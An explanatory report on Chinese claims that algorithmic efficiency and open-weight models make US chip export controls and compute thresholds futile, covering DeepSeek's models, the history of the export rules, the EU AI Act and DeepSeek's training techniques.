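# Chinese arguments that algorithmic efficiency and open models make compute controls futile

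## What are compute controls, and what did DeepSeek release?

Compute controls are government rules on the computing power used for artificial intelligence. Some restrict who may buy or rent advanced chips. Others place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Since early 2025, Chinese officials, state media and scholars have argued that such rules, especially the US restrictions on selling AI chips to China, cannot achieve their purpose. They reason that better algorithms now let Chinese firms manage without the best chips, and that hardware controls cannot stop a finished model from spreading once anyone can download it. The argument drew its force from two models that DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company then little known outside the field, released in December 2024 and January 2025.

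### Training, inference and weights

"Compute" means computing power and, by extension, the chips that supply it. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). The American firm Nvidia is the leading supplier, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns input text into output text. Training adjusts those numbers until the output is good, which usually takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. It continues for as long as people use the model, so a popular service can need a great deal of compute long after training ends.

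Engineers count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A standard approximation gives the total for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The word "active" matters because many recent models, including DeepSeek's, use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the parameters processes each token. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A model that used 500 billion parameters for every token would need ten times as much for the same text.

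A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so 10^25 FLOP would keep one chip busy for more than 300 years, or 10,000 chips for about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. This is why the speed of the links between chips matters in the export rules, as well as the speed of the chips.

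Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers multiply physical compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference date to get what they call effective compute. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms raise efficiency about threefold a year, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP today does the work of 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year ago. Developers can also save effort through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. The frontier is the group of most capable models at a given time.

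An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek offers the weights of its V4.1-Flash model on the Hugging Face website under the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. Companies often call open-weight models "open source", although many of these companies publish neither the training data nor the full training code.

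### Chip controls and training thresholds

Export controls on chips aim to limit a rival's access to compute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US controls on China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), their stated intent is to restrict China's access to advanced chips, its ability to make them, and its access to the AI applications that depend on them. The controls therefore also cover chip-making equipment, design software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Whether they apply depends on where the goods are going and who will use them, regardless of which AI model the buyer plans to use them for.

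People expect different things of these controls, so whether they are futile depends on the standard used to judge them. CSIS sets a modest standard, concluding that export controls can slow and disrupt chip smuggling and Huawei's effort to replace Nvidia, but cannot stop either. A good model from a Chinese lab shows that the controls have failed if their aim is total denial, but not obviously if their aim is delay.

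Compute thresholds, by contrast, are meant to identify models that deserve scrutiny. The main example is in the European Union's AI Act. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* explains that, under Article 51, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on grounds such as its number of users or the size of its training data. The Act's exemptions for some open-source models no longer apply once a model counts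 as a systemic risk.

Legislators chose training compute partly because developers know it in advance, since they have to reserve the chips before training starts. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. American rules have mostly used a threshold ten times higher.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10^25 FLOP | Has applied since 2 August 2025 |
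| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023), on reporting to the federal government | more than 10^26 operations | President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025), on exports of closed model weights | 10^26 operations | BIS never enforced it and removed it in November 2026 |
| California's SB 53, on safety frameworks and incident reports | more than 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
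| New York's RAISE Act, on similar duties | more than 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The United States therefore no longer has a general federal threshold, though the states have begun to fill the gap. The European threshold remains, and the Act requires the Commission to update it when technology changes. A Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons in 2025 that the number should move over time and that capability tests should supplement it, but the Commission's guidelines that July kept it at 10^25.

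Better algorithms let a company get more out of its chips, which weakens an export control if the company was short of compute to begin with. They also let a capable model fall below a legal threshold for training compute, whether or not its developer was short of chips. Evidence that such a threshold misses important models therefore doesn't show that a chip embargo has failed.

### The US chip rules since 2022

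The American controls have changed direction several times, and claims that "the sanctions" worked or failed often leave out which version was in force. The main steps were these:

- October 2022: BIS barred sales to China of chips above set limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips, which ruled out Nvidia's A100 and H100.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the limits so that they also covered the A800 and H800, versions that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.
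- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries, meant among other things to stop Chinese firms from getting compute through third countries.
- April 2025: the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, as Caixin Global (2025) records in its timeline.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.
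- August 2025: BIS approved sales of the H20 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
- January 2026: BIS moved applications to sell the more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS extended licensing to chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

The first of these rules had a flaw that bears directly on DeepSeek. It covered a chip only if the chip exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could comply by lowering one. According to CSIS, Nvidia disabled part of the A100 after manufacture by blowing tiny fuses on the chip, which slowed its links but left its processing power intact. The resulting chip, the A800, had links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Nvidia adapted the H100 into the H800 in a similar way, with some redesign. US officials had expected Chinese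 buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but the correction did not come until October 2023. Until then, Chinese firms could legally buy chips close to the best in the world. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over that year exceeded $9 billion, including some products with little use in AI.

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the H200 chip could be sold to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), an applicant for an export license must show that the sale will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the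 United States has tested the product. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule itself, also covers chips less advanced than the H200.

Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China even though it had received some licences. They also cite a Reuters report that Beijing, which wants Chinese firms to use domestic chips, had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. So the shortage of American chips in China is partly due to Chinese policy.

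A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can still rent one over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The diffusion rule would have limited this practice, but it was withdrawn. BIS (2026) describes its new rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026 and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence for any export or onward transfer of advanced chips when the seller knows that they will serve a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China or certain other countries. The requirement also applies to a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones. Data centres that already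 had such clients have 90 days to obtain a licence.

"Significant" here means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the numerical precision of its calculations. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. This threshold is also numerical, but it measures the capacity of the chips on offer, not the computation used to train any particular model. The same rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule, 18 months after BIS had stopped defending it.

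### DeepSeek and its models

DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Capital Management, is a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 and that uses machine learning to trade. Such funds often run their own data centres and work hard to get the most out of them. According to CSIS, which draws on a *Financial Times* report, High-Flyer had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022 and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had as many chips. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 to pursue artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. DeepSeek therefore began with chips that its parent had bought before the first American controls.

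DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and V3, a general-purpose language model, on 26 December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. DeepSeek published the weights and technical papers, and reported that it had trained V3 on H800s for a sum that seemed startlingly small.

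Within a week, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, a loss that CSIS puts at more than $600 billion in market value. Investors feared that if a small Chinese company could match Silicon Valley with inferior chips, the industry had overestimated how many chips it would need. The share price mostly recovered over the following weeks.

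Opinion in Washington quickly split over what the episode meant for export controls. *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025) collects the views of fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank Froman heads. One of them, Rush Doshi, described two camps. The "downplayers" suspected that DeepSeek had a hidden supply of advanced chips, and expected the controls to constrain China as AI came to need more computing power. The "hypers" thought DeepSeek had shown that a lab could cope with scarcity and that the controls were a mistake. Doshi thought it was too early to call for weaker controls. His colleague Michael Horowitz said that export controls generally only buy time.

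DeepSeek has released new models steadily since then. Its release notes, DeepSeek (2026), list updates to V3 and R1 in the spring of 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 on 1 December. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, both with open weights. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. The full release of V4-Pro followed on 13 August.

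On 10 September DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, the smallest model in a new family, with 552 billion parameters. It uses 8 billion of them to process each input token and 16 billion to generate each output token. DeepSeek reported that V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro on performance, speed and cost. Four days after the release, DeepSeek began sending all V4-Pro requests to the new model. The larger V4.1-Pro was still to come and does not appear on the release list, which runs to 13 November 2026.

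## What do Chinese officials, media and experts claim?

The claim that chip controls are futile appeared in Chinese state media within two weeks of R1's release, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave an official version of it in March 2025. Officials and newspaper columnists mostly assert the conclusion and say little about how it follows. Scientists supply the technical reasoning, and hedge it. Put together, their claims suggest an argument in five steps:

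1. American sanctions caused Chinese developers to become more efficient.
2. Efficiency replaces compute, so a lab with good algorithms can manage without the best chips.
3. Open weights spread the resulting models to anyone who wants them, beyond the reach of controls on hardware.
4. Chip controls therefore fail.
5. Legal thresholds based on training compute therefore fail too.

If efficiency replaces compute, chip controls fail whether sanctions, competition or curiosity produced the efficiency. The claim that sanctions produced it adds the charge that the controls backfired.

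The word "replaces" can also be read in two ways. It could mean that extra chips no longer give a lab much advantage, or, more weakly, that good algorithms make up for part of a shortage. Chip controls would have no effect on what Chinese labs can build only if the claim were true in the stronger sense.

### Officials and state media in early 2025

Foreign Minister Wang Yi made the best-known official statement on 7 March 2025, at a press conference during the annual session of China's legislature. A reporter from CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster, asked him about DeepSeek and technological competition with the United States. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's transcript, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025), Wang placed DeepSeek in a line of achievements that began with atomic bombs, missiles and satellites and later included the space programme,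 5G and quantum computing. He said foreign suppression had never stopped, but "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough". He added that a "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's name for strict controls on a narrow set of sensitive technologies, could not suppress innovation. Wang also offered to share the results of Chinese innovation with other countries.

He argued that China built bombs and satellites under embargo, so it will succeed in AI as well. He didn't mention algorithms, open weights or compute thresholds. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an atomic bomb is a working deterrent even if rivals built theirs years earlier, while an AI lab competes with rivals who keep improving, and a model that would have led the field two years ago may now have few users.

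State media had made the case a month earlier and in more detail. On 2 February, an opinion article on CGTN (2025) argued that the restrictions had pushed Chinese companies towards cheaper solutions instead of stalling them. Two days later, Ding Gang, a senior editor at the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, set out most of the argument in Global Times' *What US should grasp from DeepSeek’s technological leap* (2025). Ding accused Washington of wrongly believing that it could halt China's progress with blockades and that a few dominant players still controlled the world's technology. DeepSeek, he wrote, had built advanced models on limited chips through better algorithms and better use of resources. He compared the controls to blocking a main river while ignoring countless small streams, and argued that China could advance through open-source communities and its own engineers even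 if the United States restricted particular hardware and software.

Besides algorithms, Ding cited China's large stock of data, huge internet market and many engineers as reasons for confidence. These could help Chinese AI even if algorithmic efficiency turned out to be a poor substitute for chips.

Global Times' editorial *DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder innovation* (5 February 2025) said that attempts to suppress China's technological progress were "ultimately doomed to failure" and that DeepSeek had again confirmed the paradox of "sanctions driving innovation". It also said that "technological equality" undermined a strategy centred on chips, since other countries could copy DeepSeek's approach. The editorial did not define the term, but it seems to mean that cheap, capable models give a chance to those without vast computing resources.

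Global Times cited the American economist Tyler Cowen to support the claim that sanctions drive innovation. It reported him as saying that the chip ban delayed China's access to hardware but forced the development of more efficient alternatives. As reported, Cowen thus conceded that the ban had an effect. The view that the controls could backfire was also common in Washington. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that they may be speeding up China's progress, if DeepSeek's figures for its training costs were accurate.

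Liu Dongmei, Party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, a policy research institute, described the Chinese response in military terms. *AI spread validates power of human progress* (Liu, 2025), an opinion article for the state-run China Daily, called it "computing guerrilla warfare" and likened DeepSeek's path to "encircling cities from the countryside", Mao Zedong's strategy in the civil war. Liu wrote that Chinese companies were getting better performance from the same computing power by combining different kinds of chips and compressing their models.

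Liu argues more broadly that administrative measures can no longer block a technology when there is market demand for it. The article's main precedent is the United States' restriction of encryption exports in the 1990s, which Liu says sped up the spread of open protocols such as PGP, a program for encrypting email. The precedent fits downloadable models better than chips. PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, so anyone who had one could use a copy. Nobody can copy a chip over the internet, and the largest open models need many advanced chips to run.

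Liu also gets basic facts about DeepSeek wrong. The article describes a team that trained a trillion-parameter model on consumer graphics cards, abandoned the Transformer (the standard design for language models) for an alternative called Hyena, and got its computing power through "crowd-funding". V3 is a Transformer with 671 billion parameters and was trained on H800s, which are data-centre chips. These errors make the hardware seem almost irrelevant.

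*AI大模型之战* ("The battle of the large AI models"), a 2025 cover story in the Shanghai news magazine Xinmin Weekly, claimed that American barriers had collapsed because they could neither cut off the flow of hardware completely nor hold back leaps in algorithmic efficiency. Guo Jin, a researcher at a Shanghai branch of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, told the magazine that DeepSeek had moved the race from computing power to data and algorithms.

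The same cover story then cast doubt on this view. By mid-February Nvidia's share price had passed its level from before the January crash, mainly, Xinmin Weekly said, because even the strongest algorithm still needs compute. The magazine noted that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had all announced higher spending on computing since DeepSeek's breakthrough. Alphabet alone planned to invest $75 billion in 2025, 42% more than the year before. The magazine concluded that efficiency was drawing companies into an even wilder race for compute.

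The timing helps explain the editorials' triumphant tone. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) traces Chinese AI policy to two main influences, economic growth and confidence in the country's technology. In early 2025, the two moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, as DeepSeek raised confidence while the economy struggled.

### Scientists and scholars

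Wu Yanjun, deputy director of the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the clearest technical case for this argument. *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development* (Wu, 2025), a paper in the academy's policy journal, attributes DeepSeek's success to using software to make up for limited hardware, spreading through open source, and building an ecosystem around the model.

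The paper's main evidence for the power of software comes from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who measured how long one computer took to multiply two grids of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, known as matrices. A simple program in the language Python took 25,552 seconds, or about seven hours. Rewriting it in C, a faster language, made it 47 times as fast. The researchers then split the work across the processor's cores, organised it to use memory well and used special instructions that handle several numbers at once. These changes cut the time to 0.41 seconds, more than 60,000 times as fast as the Python program on the same computer. Wu compared this with DeepSeek's use of PTX, a low-level language that gives programmers finer control over Nvidia's chips.

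The example shows that careless software can waste a lot of compute, but also that tuning can recover only so much. In the figures Wu reproduced, the fastest program reached about 40% of the machine's theoretical peak speed, so further tuning could make the same calculation at most two and a half times as fast. Leading AI labs in the US and China already tune their code heavily, which puts them near the fast end of this range. They can still save compute by designing models that need fewer calculations, but the matrix multiplication example doesn't show how much.

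Wu then connected efficiency to openness. People can download software within minutes, whereas hardware-based solutions spread slowly. Wu argued that DeepSeek's advance could never have spread so fast if it had depended on a giant data centre or a custom chip. DeepSeek's app reached 16 million downloads in its first 18 days, against 9 million for ChatGPT in its first month. These figures measure popularity more than loss of control, because the app's users still depend on DeepSeek's servers.

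Wu said open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. A company such as Huawei can adapt DeepSeek's models to its own chips because DeepSeek has published the weights and core code, but it cannot do this with OpenAI's closed models. Wu saw this as the start of a Chinese system running from applications through models to domestic chips.

But Wu still counted limits on the supply of Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's CUDA software, among the biggest obstacles to Chinese self-reliance in AI. CUDA, the platform most developers use to program Nvidia's chips, includes PTX. Wu also warned that nearly all the main Chinese open-source models are published through GitHub, an American website owned by Microsoft, which might one day restrict access.

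Li Guojie, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, challenged the reasoning behind the controls in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* ("Thoughts on the path of AI development prompted by DeepSeek") (Li, 2025). In Li's account, the Americans reasoned that AI needs great computing power, that Nvidia makes the best chips for it, and that whoever controls the sale of those chips can therefore dominate AI. Li argued that DeepSeek had ended the "superstition" that high compute and high investment were the only way forward, and had shown that better chip manufacturing does not guarantee supremacy in AI.

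Li mainly criticised the "scaling law", the observation that language models improve predictably when developers increase their size, training data and compute. He argued that it is a generalisation from a few years of experience, not a law of physics. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, OpenAI increased the number of parameters about tenfold, the number of chips nearly 24-fold and the total computation nearly 70-fold. Li wrote that no industry can keep multiplying its inputs at that rate, just as airliners stopped getting faster and processors stopped gaining clock speed. This suggests that growth in compute must slow eventually, but it doesn't establish when. Until then, a lab with more chips may keep its lead.

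Li saw no basis for declaring that scaling had reached its end, and wrote that DeepSeek's success did not negate the importance of computing power. He expected inference to become the main source of demand for computing power, because far more machines run models than train them. DeepSeek also had not fully ended its reliance on CUDA. He recommended getting the most out of limited compute while giving Chinese chips a larger share of the market.

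Li was bolder about openness, writing that companies anywhere could download DeepSeek's models and adapt them to their own needs, even with the internet disconnected. He accused American AI companies of exaggerating the safety risks of open models so that regulators would hold those models back. He also wrote that more companies would turn to Chinese suppliers if the United States kept putting up obstacles.

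Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing from outside China, argued in a February 2025 Project Syndicate essay that the export controls had "the opposite effect" from the one intended, because they spurred the innovations that would let Chinese firms challenge American ones. The Strategist reprinted the essay as *Will DeepSeek upend US tech dominance?*

Zhang also asked why American companies had not found the same savings, since researchers had long known that cheaper models were possible. She answered that they had little reason to look, because the largest suppliers of chips and cloud computing had invested in the leading AI developers and profited when the whole industry needed more compute. Chinese firms, she argued, had to economise because sanctions kept them from buying the best chips. She concluded only that clever software can compensate "at least partly" for inferior hardware.

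That qualification remained common among Chinese experts. In a January 2026 newspaper article, *中国AI发展趋势前瞻* ("The outlook for AI in China"), Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, praised China's turn to lighter models, smarter designs and lower prices. But he also said that the scaling law had not failed and that AI still needed compute and data as its foundation.

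### Who asserts which step

The table shows how far each text goes. "Partly" means that the writer implies the step, qualifies it or asserts only a weaker version.

| Text | 1. Sanctions caused efficiency | 2. Efficiency replaces compute | 3. Open weights escape control | 4. Chip controls fail | 5. Thresholds fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Yi (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
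| Ding Gang (Global Times) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Editorial (Global Times) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Liu | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wu | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Li | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Angela Huyue Zhang | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |

The specialists are more cautious than the newspapers about whether efficiency can replace compute. Wu and Li both treat efficiency as a way to cope with a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had described the embargo on advanced chips as a bigger problem than money.

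Few Chinese scholars, if any, state the fifth step outright. Li comes close when he accuses American companies of using regulation against open models, as does Liu in writing that the spread of technology makes national regulations "increasingly powerless". Neither mentions a threshold based on training compute. Western writers have made the argument explicitly. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) uses DeepSeek to argue that regulators who rely mainly on such thresholds risk missing how AI affects people. Pinsent Masons reported that DeepSeek's rise prompted officials in Brussels to consider changing the European threshold.

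Chinese debates about regulation have focused on other questions. In *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China"), Sun Xiaoxia (2026), a law professor at Zhejiang University, proposed that a future Chinese law should consider whether a system's abilities and powers of judgment suit its task. Sun criticised the EU's AI Act for sorting systems mainly by their field of use, but did not discuss its compute threshold. In September 2024, the Associated Press reported that China's government was itself considering using computing power to decide which systems needed safeguards. The Chinese technology site Laoyaoba carried the story in translation.

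Chinese writers may have had less reason to criticize compute thresholds, which do not stop Chinese companies from buying chips. Yet thresholds are easier to argue against, because efficiency gains that replace only part of the compute can undermine them.

### What changed by November 2026

On 12 November 2026, a few days before Washington extended its controls to remote access, the Chinese edition of Global Times published *美国收紧对华AI芯片限制，中国为何反而打开技术大门？* ("As the US tightens AI chip limits on China, why is China opening the door to its technology?"). The commentary described China as breaking through a rising barrier by simultaneously making its own chips, improving the software that runs on them, and sharing the results as open source.

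Its main example was ForgeKernel, a system that the Chinese AI company ModelBest developed from research with Tsinghua University. ForgeKernel uses AI to write operators, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a particular chip. It tests each operator on the chip and revises the code based on the results. In late October it ranked first on official tests for both Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's, and ModelBest then made it public. Li Yuxuan, a chief scientist at the company, told the newspaper that the method could cut the time it takes to adapt software to a chip from months to days.

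In early 2025, efficiency and openness were supposed to make a shortage of advanced chips unimportant. In this later commentary, they are meant to help China get more computing power out of its own chips, which makes sense only if computing power is worth having. Li Yuxuan acknowledged that China had built chips whose software was too immature to use their full potential.

The commentary also contained evidence that open models are of limited use to people without the machines to run them. In October, 47 university teachers from 34 countries attended a course in Beijing on open computing for AI. Global Times quoted an organiser as saying that the shortage of compute was their most painful problem. Some had no equipment, and others had learned the methods but could not count on steady access to computing power at home.

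On 17 November, the day after BIS filed the rule on remote access, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". He said Washington was unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries and harming the legitimate rights of Chinese companies, and promised "necessary steps" in response, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting global supply chains, and threatened countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In these reports, neither ministry says that the rule would fail or that Chinese firms could manage without the chips.

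These complaints of harm also served a diplomatic purpose. The commerce ministry issued its warning days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. A government that wants a concession has more reason to stress the damage a rule does than to call it harmless. Wang Yi had already complained of "unjustified external suppression" in March 2025, so the change lies in what the ministries left out. That omission may owe as much to the summit as to a new view of compute.

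The clearest concession came two weeks later in a Global Times news report, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), which said Chinese analysts thought tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing power. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications analyst, said the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time". He pointed to the high cost of large training clusters and named the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as a remaining bottleneck for Chinese chipmaking.

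Xiang was now optimistic about practical AI instead. He thought China could match or even beat the United States in making it cheap and widely available. Other analysts told Tao that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could already handle many inference tasks, and that a prolonged halt in Nvidia's shipments would speed up the switch to them. In 2025 the newspaper's opinion pages had celebrated a Chinese model that rivalled the best in America. Its analysts now accepted a lasting gap at the frontier and measured success by how many people could afford to use AI.

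### Can controls be both futile and harmful?

China's critics can reasonably ask why Beijing objects so strongly to chip controls that supposedly do not work. If the controls make no difference to Chinese AI, lifting them would not help it, and if they speed up Chinese innovation, Beijing should want Washington to keep them.

Controls could be both futile and harmful. They might fail to stop China from building strong models but still raise costs for Chinese companies, disrupt supply chains and deprive American firms of sales. The Global Times editorial of February 2025 made this kind of complaint when it said that chip restrictions had repeatedly hurt American technology companies. This position is consistent, but it doesn't account for the foreign ministry's accusation that Washington is suppressing China's high-tech industries. If the controls do suppress those industries, they are at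 least partly achieving what their critics say they were designed to do.

A stronger version of the argument is that controls hurt China now but will fail in the long run. Liu suggested this in 2025 by comparing them to a dam, which may divert a flood for a time but eventually speeds up the formation of new channels. The consultancy Oxford Analytica similarly forecast that sanctions would complicate China's AI plans in the short term but might stimulate Chinese technology in the longer term. The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* (2025) likewise argued that export controls can succeed and still miss their ultimate strategic goal.

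On this reading, Beijing can demand an end to the controls and predict their failure without contradicting itself, since Chinese companies would rather avoid years of shortage even if they expect to overcome it. The government has also reportedly held back approval for imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which fits this reading because Beijing seems to have accepted a tighter supply of compute now in return for a larger market for domestic chips later.

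But this reading gives up the strong claim that efficiency replaces compute. If efficiency did replace compute, the controls would not hurt Chinese AI even now. Anyone who defends export controls as a way to gain time could accept most of the remaining argument. The disagreement would then be about how long the delay lasts and how much it matters. A year's delay matters little if AI improves slowly and everyone eventually reaches the same capabilities, but it could matter a great deal if the leading labs can use that year to have their models speed up further research.

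The long-run claim is also hard to refute because it has no date. Liu did not say when the new channels would form, and Xiang did not say how long "quite some time" might be. We could test the prediction only if its supporters said when they expect Chinese labs to match the American frontier, or Chinese factories to supply the chips that Nvidia cannot.

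## How did DeepSeek train strong models with less compute?

DeepSeek saved compute mainly by building a very large model and using only a small part of it on each token. It also trained with less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, and organised the work so that its chips spent less time waiting for each other. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth of what Meta had used a few months earlier to train Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest open-weight model with a conventional design.

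### Experts that work on only some tokens

V3 has 61 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself and holds most of the parameters. A conventional "dense" model uses all the feed-forward parameters for every token. In all but its first three layers, V3 splits the feed-forward part into 257 smaller networks called experts.

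According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), one of these experts processes every token. A small routing calculation scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, and the eight with the highest scores process it too. V3 then adds up those eight experts' outputs, weighted by score. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, on any one token.

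Routers tend to send too many tokens to the same few experts, which can overload the chips that hold those experts while the rest sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted each expert's chance of selection after every training step, lowering it slightly for overloaded experts and raising it slightly for underused ones.

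DeepSeek tested this method on a model with 229 billion parameters. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 70.7 to 74.5, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

This design reduces calculation but not storage. The model might use any expert for the next token, so the chips must hold all 671 billion parameters.

### Multi-head latent attention

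To generate each token, a model uses all the tokens before it. To avoid repeating calculations, chips store two sets of numbers for each earlier token: keys, which help determine how relevant the token is, and values, which carry its content. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text, and reading it from memory often takes longer than the calculations themselves.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2, compresses the keys and values into one much shorter list. In V3 the list has 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position. At two bytes per number, the cache takes:

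(512 + 64) × 2 bytes × 61 layers = 70,272 bytes per token

V3 makes 128 such comparisons in parallel in each layer. Storing separate, uncompressed keys and values for all of them would take 57 times as much memory as V3 uses. Other developers had also shrunk the cache, but by less. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives cache sizes of 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Qwen2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs about 7 gigabytes and Llama about 52.

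The smaller cache mostly makes the finished model more efficient to run. It does little for the main training run, which processes whole passages at once and needs no cache. But it does help with training a reasoning model such as R1, because the model has to write millions of long practice answers.

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the token after next, an idea from earlier research that gives the model more to learn from each passage. In a test on a large model, this training raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 44.5 to 53.7, although the MMLU score again slipped slightly. When V3 generates text, it uses the extra prediction as a draft, which it then checks. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these drafts pass, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

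### 8-bit training and busier chips

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits halves the memory and in theory doubles the speed, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Numbers in a group share a scale, and one unusually large number can make that scale so coarse that the small ones round to zero.

DeepSeek dealt with this by giving a separate scale to every 128 numbers in the data passing through the model and to every block of 128 by 128 weights. It also found that Nvidia's chips lost precision when adding up long series of 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It kept the most sensitive calculations, including attention and routing, at higher precision. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the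 model's prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to travel between chips. DeepSeek estimated that this communication would have taken about as long as the calculations. The H800 made this worse because its links carry 400 gigabytes a second within a server, compared with 900 for the H100.

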